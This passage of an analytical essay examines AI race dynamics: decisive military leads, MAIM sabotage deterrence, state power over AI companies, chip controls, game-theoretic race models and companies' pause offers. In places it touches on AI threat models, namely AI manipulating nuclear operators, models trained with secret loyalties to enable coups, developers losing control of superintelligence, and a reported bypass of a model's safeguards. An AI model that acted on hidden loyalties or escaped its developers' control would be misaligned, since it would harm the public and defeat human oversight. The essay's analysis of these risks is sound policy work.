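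The outcomes wouldn't be independent, and AI could make the most difference here. If every launcher relied on the same communications system, one flaw might disable them all. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gives this kind of reason for not relying on nuclear deterrence. He suggests that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. But if the shared weakness turned out not to exist, the whole attack would fail, and the attacker couldn't fully test its plan without starting the war.

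Specialists disagree about how well nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making them easier to destroy. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI specifically, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote that AI was unlikely to give any government enough confidence to attack. While the leading country is still preparing, the threatened country could also build more warheads, move them more often, use decoys, or authorize commanders to launch if they lose contact with the capital. Most of these steps would take months or a few years, though some could be quicker. They would help preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

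### Economic growth

A state could also try to outgrow its rival. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of economic and military power, and thinks AI's ability to build better AI could speed up growth further. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. The faster one would be twice as large after three years, and ten times as large after about ten. Growth of 30 percent a year would be extraordinary for a large, rich economy, so outgrowing a rival would take years even on very optimistic assumptions.

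Even a tenfold economic advantage wouldn't by itself let one nuclear power dictate to another. North Korea is very poor, but its nuclear weapons make much richer countries reluctant to attack it. The leader would have to spend its wealth on weakening the rival's deterrent, for example with missile defences, and the rival would see much of this. If the rival were China, it could meanwhile buy or copy the new technology, or use AI in its own factories. It could also threaten the supply of chips from Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. If other countries grew more slowly, the leader would gain influence in trade and diplomacy long before it could disarm any of them.

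### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The US tested the first atomic bomb, a weapon that could destroy a city, in July 1945. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, didn't test one until four years later, on 29 August 1949.

The Soviet government didn't behave as if it had lost. It rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and began blockading West Berlin that June. The US flew in food and coal for almost a year and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it never issued an ultimatum.

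One reason is that the US had very few bombs, about 9 in the middle of 1946 and 50 two years later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. American leaders were also reluctant to start another war so soon after the last one, but some future leaders with a similar advantage might not be.

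The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union had one nearly four years earlier, partly because its scientists copied the American design using details from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies. A state leading in AI could also misjudge how long its advantage would last, and a rival that stole its model's weights would catch up even faster than the Soviet Union did.

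An AI lead would be more worrying than the US nuclear monopoly in two ways. An AI system might improve both weapons and itself, which an atomic bomb can't do. A government with enough chips could also run a million copies of a new model within days, whereas the US needed years to build a few hundred bombs. But four years of nuclear monopoly weren't enough to be decisive, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent. China and Russia already have nuclear weapons, so a lead of a few months would have to produce something remarkable to be decisive against them.

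### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival achieve dominance. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

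Under MAIM, a state acts before a rival's project succeeds, whereas under nuclear mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, which is close to full RSI. They point out that rivals such as Russia wouldn't trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even allies would be threatened if the developer lost control of it.

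This works only if states can see a bid for dominance in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could, and David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that intelligence agencies will be watching AI projects anyway.

Anthropic's experience supports the critics, since the company has failed to notice an acceleration in time, and even METR's team inside the company could estimate the speed-up only roughly. A foreign spy might steal better evidence than METR was allowed to publish, but would still have to interpret it. There is also no sharp line between supervised research and full recursion, so if Anthropic gave Claude slightly more freedom every month, it would be unclear when Chinese leaders should act. Hendrycks and Khoja think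 vague red lines can still deter, as they do in cyber conflict, and that governments can clarify them by talking. Their argument seems right for an attack that causes a blackout, which everyone can see, but less convincing for a change in how one company's software makes decisions.

The threat of sabotage also has to be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects are vulnerable now. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. But Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so attackers might have to hit many sites that also serve ordinary customers. If the leader used its AI to secure its own networks, it would become harder to sabotage electronically, and the follower would have to choose between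 giving up and making a much more violent attack.

That makes escalation the biggest problem with MAIM. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to attacks on its programme, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and an American president would be under great pressure to retaliate. American officials considered a similar attack in 1963 and 1964, when they discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before it had a bomb, and decided against it. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built in remote places partly so that an attack would kill fewer people, which would reduce the danger of escalation but not remove it.

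Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, since the risk of losing a project can deter its developer either way. Yet they also want states to use increasingly severe sabotage to communicate their discomfort. A developer won't get that message from a training run that fails for no apparent reason, so the saboteur has to reveal itself, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

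Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that MAIM might not deter anyone even if all this worked. A country that stops its AI project for fear of sabotage loses the project, which is also the worst that sabotage could do to it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a race slower and more expensive, and could push states towards inspections that both sides would accept. These benefits are more modest than preventing superintelligence, but probably more realistic.

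They also argue that most of the dangers critics describe come from the race itself, and would exist even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. This is largely true, because a government that expects to lose its independence has reasons to consider sabotage whether or not it has a theory of deterrence. The months before a lead becomes decisive could therefore be the most dangerous for the leader, since rivals could still attack and would have the most reason to.

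### Who would hold the lead?

So far, "the leader" has meant a state, but in the US private companies own the best models. In the spring of 2026, the White House was still negotiating for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The National Security Agency had it, but the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks did not. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in response.

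In June, the US government showed how quickly it could stop a company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and said other public models could do the same things.

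The restrictions lasted 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. By the time the government lifted the restrictions, the company had agreed to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

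The episode suggests that a company can't keep a decisive lead from its own government for long, at least while it depends on that government's courts and police. But stopping a company is easier than making it help. The government switched off Fable in an evening, whereas its dispute with Anthropic over military uses had gone on for months. An order that keeps foreign researchers away from the best model could shrink the country's lead if those researchers were using that model to build its successor. American law also limits the government's power over companies. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

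Chinese leaders face fewer legal limits. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. A Chinese company far ahead in AI would have little chance of refusing its government's requests.

Companies have occasionally gained powers normally held by states. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India. The British government took over its territories in 1858, only after the company had governed large parts of them for about a century. An AI company's advantage might grow much faster. Amodei therefore doubts that either companies or governments can safely have full control over very capable AI, and wants each to be able to check the other.

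A small group could also use AI to take power inside a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at Forethought, examines this risk. People who attempt a coup normally need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do these people's work would remove that obstacle. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built in during training, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models. It recommends that developers train AI to obey the law, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

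Their argument applies even if no lead is ever decisive between states. A model that could replace a country's security services could help someone take over that country long before it could defeat another country's nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons offer no protection against a coup at home. Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons and that governments ban their domestic use. Keeping the best model secret from foreign rivals increases the risk of a coup, because fewer people inside the country can see what the model does or use it to defend themselves.

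### Official aims and chip controls

Both governments say they want to lead in AI, though neither has publicly said it wants a decisive lead in Bostrom's sense. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, makes unchallenged technological dominance a national security goal. Much of the plan is about building data centres faster, cutting regulations and getting other countries to buy American AI. Amodei thinks this treats AI too much like telecommunications, where governments want to spread their own technology abroad. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and makes it more attractive for other countries to join.

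In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and aims for AI agents and similar tools to be widely used across the economy by 2027. Chinese leaders also present themselves as supporters of international cooperation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation and warned against AI becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. But Chinese officials are watching American models closely, and the head of Chinese intelligence has expressed concerns like those of Western agencies about what frontier AI could do in cyberspace, as Martin notes.

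China's government could see Amodei's coalition as the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. Amodei says that each member would keep its sovereignty and that ideally every country would join. But he also describes China's government as an adversary and says that a three-year lead could make China's army obsolete, so it has little reason to feel reassured.

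Chip controls are the main way the US tries to keep its lead. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued rules in January 2026 for reviewing sales case by case. In June 2026, Amodei still credited the controls with much of the American lead, and wanted Congress to tighten them by passing two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

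The government's order to Anthropic in June applied export controls to the models themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client guide, calls this an escalation. Controls on chips can have a broader effect than controls on models. A follower that can't use an American model may be able to use an open-weight one a few months later, but a shortage of chips limits everything it does with any model, including research on the next one.

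How much chip controls matter depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. Companies use a chip for several years, so chips sold to China in 2026 would still support Chinese research in 2028. If Kokotajlo is right that companies could automate AI research in 2027, the chips each country already has or has ordered could largely determine its position. If Erdil's median date of 2040 is more accurate, Chinese manufacturers would have more than a decade to develop their own chips, and American controls would give them a strong reason to do so.

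## Do the companies' statements make the race faster?

Nobody knows whether companies will automate AI research in 2027, in 2040 or not at all, but governments and investors have to decide now how many chips to buy or to keep from others. Much of their evidence comes from the AI companies. When Anthropic or OpenAI reports that AI is speeding up its research, regulators may become more cautious, but rivals may also decide they need to hurry.

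### What models of racing predict

The best-known model of such a race is older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). It also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

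c − s

finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

How much risk a team accepts depends partly on enmity, e, which measures how much it minds a rival winning. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

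Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If both teams know these figures, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead, so the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. At that level, the rival could only tie even if it dropped all its precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the rival could overtake it by doing so.

If each team knows only its own capability, it does best in this example by choosing a safety level equal to half that capability. The leader chooses 0.75, and the chance of a disaster falls to 25 percent. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions. Cutting safety slightly would make a team more likely to win, but the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway cancels out the benefit.

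Knowing a rival's capability can also make the leader more cautious. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the leader would be so far ahead that it could take full precautions and still win. But close races are common enough in the model that more knowledge increases the risk, averaged over all possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Average risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
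|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

As an exception, knowing more lowers the risk when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when the teams know everything and 78 percent when they know only their own capability.

Public progress reports move companies from the middle row of the table towards the bottom one. The model predicts that such reports are most dangerous when a race is close, and the leading companies seem to be only months apart. But the model leaves out most of the benefits of publishing. In the model, regulators can't react to what they learn, and no team can copy another's safety methods.

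Lower enmity also reduces the risk more than secrecy does. Hiding rivals' capabilities cuts the risk from 42 to 33 percent, while halving enmity cuts it to 23 percent. A company might therefore do more harm by describing a rival's victory as intolerable than by publishing its own progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

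The effect of information also depends on what it is about. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, as long as the other does too. If each can see immediately when its rival stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will stop too. If they find out slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

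Seeing a rival stop therefore helps, although Fudenberg and Koh find that quick detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. This doesn't contradict the older model, in which no firm can stop and each chooses only how careful to be. But a company that publishes its coding statistics tells rivals that it hasn't stopped, which doesn't reassure them.

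Warnings can also reveal progress, even without technical details. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can publish it to help others defend themselves. If it does, a rival learns that the danger is real, but also infers that the company is probably further ahead than the rival had thought. Companies with a valuable lead have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. A warning is therefore weaker evidence of a lead than it first appears.

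Ding shows that if a company's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings make everyone safer on balance. The company wouldn't issue a warning that might provoke a rival to speed up unless it expected the warning to reduce the risk more than the rival's response would raise it. This reasoning fails if the company also gains publicity or some other outside reward. In an example with invented numbers and a modest outside reward, a rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, and the warnings still reduce the overall risk slightly. When the reward roughly doubles, the rival always speeds up and the warnings increase the risk. Anthropic published its June account of self-improvement while preparing to sell shares, so it can't rely on the result for companies with no outside reward.

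*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced by repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased the chance of a setback at the end. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so.

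They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. Each player's risks also affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment makes it plausible that learning of a rival's lead encourages risk-taking, but it can't show how much a company would change its plans.

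### Talk of a decisive lead

A company that says a lead would be decisive gives other countries a reason to compete, but also to attack or negotiate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumption behind most arguments for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The paper points out that, if so, an American project would give rivals a reason to steal or sabotage it, or even to risk war. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be catastrophic for the country that built it.

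Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the idea that racing is every state's best choice whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They describe a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from holding back and

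2p + (1 − p)

from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than one in nine.

Talk about winning could do harm, by the same arithmetic. If leaders believe that racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, they should hold back only if p is more than one half. If they think it is worth more than 10, they should race however much they trust the other side. Katzke and Futerman would reply that nobody should value racing that highly, because it also brings a danger of war and loss of control. But political leaders might hear about the benefits of winning from companies without accepting the argument about the danger. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gave China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

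*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. They are most likely to race when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, if losing control looks more costly, or if the states are less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe.

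In this model, Anthropic and OpenAI's recent warnings that people could lose control of AI should encourage states to pause. But their statements also make self-improvement sound close and valuable, which should encourage states to race. How governments respond will depend on which part they find more believable.

Researchers were worried about the effects of calling AI development a race years before the current talk of self-improvement. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that either an actual race or merely describing AI development as one could encourage people to cut corners, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that countries should worry less about falling behind than about the effects of believing in a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) made a similar point about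 military AI, adding that fear of a race could lead countries to deploy systems they hadn't tested properly.

The American belief in a "missile gap" is an example of a false claim feeding an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States already had.

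The build-up continued after the discovery. Kennedy had sped up missile programmes soon after taking office, and the US went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, while the Soviet Union worked to catch up. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the US wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The air force and its contractors also wanted more missiles, so the missile gap wasn't the only reason for the build-up, but McNamara was unusually well placed to judge how much the gap mattered.

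Khrushchev's case suggests that knowledge isn't always dangerous. Accurate information can slow a race if the participants have been overestimating one another. An unverified boast is more dangerous, because rivals prepare for the worst and can't easily discover that they were wrong. Claims about AI progress have better support than Khrushchev's did, since METR has checked some of them. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind Anthropic's statement that it has crossed its own acceleration threshold.

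### What have the statements changed so far?

Investors are the audience most likely to respond quickly. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed after Anthropic's June post that the latest very large early investments were in start-ups working on self-improvement. But deals of that size usually take weeks or months to negotiate, so some of the investors had probably made up their minds before the post appeared. They could also see how good coding agents had become. Spencer's observation shows only that the post and the investments came at about the same time.

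The share price reaction in September is better evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, notes that AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. Share prices react quickly enough to link a fall to a particular weekend's news. Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would delay its share sale, so investors had more than one reason to sell. Still, if company leaders can lower share prices by talking about restraint, they can probably raise them by talking about progress. That would give them an incentive to sound optimistic, and higher share prices would make it cheaper for them to raise money for chips.

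There is less evidence about how the statements affect recruiting. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so the company's reputation evidently affects hiring. A claim to be close to self-improvement might attract people who want to work on the most advanced systems, but nobody has published figures that separate this effect from that of pay or model quality. Musk's 2016 demand for higher pay offers at OpenAI is a clearer case, but he was reacting to his beliefs about DeepMind's intentions, not to a public statement about self-improvement.

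Rival companies noticed Anthropic's June post. OpenAI soon reported early signs of self-improvement in its own systems, and Sakana AI, a Japanese research organisation, launched an "RSI Lab". But OpenAI had announced its timetable for an automated AI researcher more than seven months earlier, so the post can't have started that project, though it may have influenced how OpenAI described its work. Ding is similarly cautious about Anthropic's April warning that Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, but the programme had existed since February, and public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

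According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a competitor's breakthrough. This is the best evidence that signals of progress can speed up a rival, because OpenAI itself connects the two events. But pointing existing agents at a mathematics problem is much easier than bringing forward a training run or building a data centre. OpenAI was also responding to a rumour, which it could have heard even if no company had published anything.

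To find out whether statements also affect training, researchers would need to know what a rival had planned before the statement. Ding suggests comparing the rival's actions with its existing schedules for computing and releases. Researchers should also separate new work on capabilities from defensive steps, such as giving security teams earlier access to a model. Companies rarely publish those schedules, but outside evaluators working inside the companies could see some of them.

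Politicians' language has become more competitive. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's more recent claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some company leaders had already been saying similar things. But governments also had their own reasons to compete. China's 2030 goal and the main American chip controls both came before ChatGPT, and although the companies' statements may have strengthened these policies, they didn't create them.

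Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who assume otherwise could repeat the missile-gap mistake and provoke the race they fear. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials would have to judge whether he was speaking for his company, for his government, or mainly to investors.

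### The case against the companies

Some of the strongest criticism has come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

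Connor Martin thinks warnings like these helped make self-improvement a mainstream political issue. If so, Coxon's and Hubinger's statements may have contributed to the calls for a slowdown that followed within days. Neither was promoting a product. An employee who resigns gives up pay and influence to speak, so outsiders have more reason to believe the warning than if it were issued alongside a new model.

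In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Staff who left would deprive the companies of skilled labour and make it harder for them to present themselves as responsible, but would also leave more decisions to colleagues who worry less about safety. Whether their departure would slow the race depends on how easily a company could replace them and whether managers had been listening to them. Automation makes staff easier to replace, so they may influence a company more by leaving now than by leaving later.

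The following month, a group of public figures attacked Anthropic by name. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman among the signatories, along with Nobel laureates and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The signatories called on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and also signed, accused Anthropic's executives of being two-faced for warning the public about self-improvement while telling investors that it gives them a competitive advantage.

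In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors about both the acceleration and the danger, which supports much of this accusation. Both claims can be true, but a company that believes in the danger needs a good reason to pursue the acceleration. The institute also points out that Anthropic abandoned a promise to pause unsafe development. Its historical evidence is weaker. The institute treats the "AI self-teaching" in the 2023 pitch deck as an early plan for recursive self-improvement, but this was only a training method.

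In June, Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) publicised Anthropic's warning about self-improvement and its suggestion that companies consider a pause. The institute later condemned Anthropic for carrying on, which is consistent with welcoming the warning. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for laws requiring its competitors to stop too. Stopping first would be a sacrifice that rivals could see, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it would work only if they wanted to stop as well.

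Other critics think the talk is mainly marketing. Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that Anthropic published the June post a week after filing confidential paperwork for its share sale, which made some observers suspicious. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". His description is the most convincing, since Anthropic's founders were warning about rapid AI progress long before the share sale. But even a sincere statement can speed up the race, because rivals respond to what they think it reveals about Anthropic's progress.

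David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to favor itself over its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules. But the Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of almost the opposite, saying it refused to support a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Anthropic might want rules strict enough to hinder smaller competitors but too weak to hinder itself. To show this, critics would need to examine who gains from each provision, because a company could support regulation in general for either honest or selfish reasons.

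AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complains that talk of an AI doomsday weakens the case for regulation. If governments imagine an all-powerful machine, they may compete to own it, which attracts investment and makes limits on the industry look unpatriotic. This kind of competition is visible in American politics. But since September, fear of self-improvement has also led company leaders to ask for a slower pace, so talk of extreme danger doesn't always help the industry.

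### "Race to the top" and the case for speaking

Amodei's main reply is that a responsible company can improve its competitors' behaviour. He says it can develop safety methods that others adopt, use responsible practices to attract talented people, and publish analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. He calls this a "race to the top", but he doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

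Amodei's most specific evidence concerns recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because researchers are scarce and expensive. But he names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company may become interested in a practice without adopting it.

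The timing of the companies' safety policies seems to support him. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy the following May. But governments were also pressing companies to explain how they would handle dangerous models, and the British government asked for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic can't assume from the timing alone that its policy caused the later ones, just as critics can't assume that one company's statement made another speed up.

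Competition can also lower safety standards. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors continued. The new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but if every company only matched the others, none would raise the standard.

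Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which makes it harder to justify staying at the front. Anthropic would need to show that the extra influence it gains from leading outweighs the extra speed it causes, and Amodei doesn't estimate either. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

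A simpler defence of the companies' statements doesn't depend on who is ahead. If AI is beginning to speed up its own development, the public needs to know before the process goes much further. In its June post, Anthropic gave outsiders data they hadn't seen before, and it wanted people outside AI companies to help decide what to do. If the companies had kept quiet, their rivals might still have learned a good deal from new employees, rumours and spies, while legislators and voters learned much less.

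This is a strong argument for disclosing risks, but a company can do that without giving every detail to its competitors. Ding compares a system with only public warnings to one in which companies can also report dangers confidentially to the people who need to defend against them. In one example, 61 percent of public warnings make a rival speed up without the confidential option, and 8 percent do with it. The warnings and reports together also reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much as public warnings alone. A confidential report about a software flaw can protect almost everyone who uses the software. Confidential reporting is less suitable for a question such as whether AI should design its own successors, because the public can't debate it if only officials and evaluators have the evidence.

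Anthropic may have kept useful methods from rivals by removing much of the evidence from METR's report. But the published conclusion still gave those rivals a reason to hurry, and the public has less evidence for judging whether the acceleration will last.

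## What have companies and governments offered to slow the race?

If one company's progress makes its rivals hurry, a company that slows down alone may fall behind without slowing anyone else. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to stop training models it couldn't make safe. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for common limits on AI development. Most of their offers so far are small or depend on competitors and governments acting too.

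### Anthropic's old promise and its conditional offer

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 essay, calls the idea behind such policies "evaluation-gated scaling". A company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the results determine whether it may train more capable ones. The company should state in advance which abilities it can handle with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. The essay presents this as a concrete alternative to vague calls for a pause.

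Anthropic's policy bound only Anthropic, which also ran the tests and could rewrite the rules, as it did in February. Anthropic then promised to match its competitors' safety efforts, and said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It is hard to tell who is leading a close race, which was also a problem with OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop and assist a rival. If three companies each think another is slightly ahead, none of them has to delay.

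In June, Anthropic made a broader offer in *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. This was weaker than a promise, and the systems for proving a slowdown or pause didn't exist, so the offer didn't yet require Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic's institute said it would help develop these systems.

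Anthropic acknowledged that one company could pause immediately by itself, but thought this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because another company would take the lead and the world would still have no process for deciding what to do next. It also said that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. One company can't write those rules for everyone, but Anthropic could have said which ones it would accept.

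### What changed over the summer

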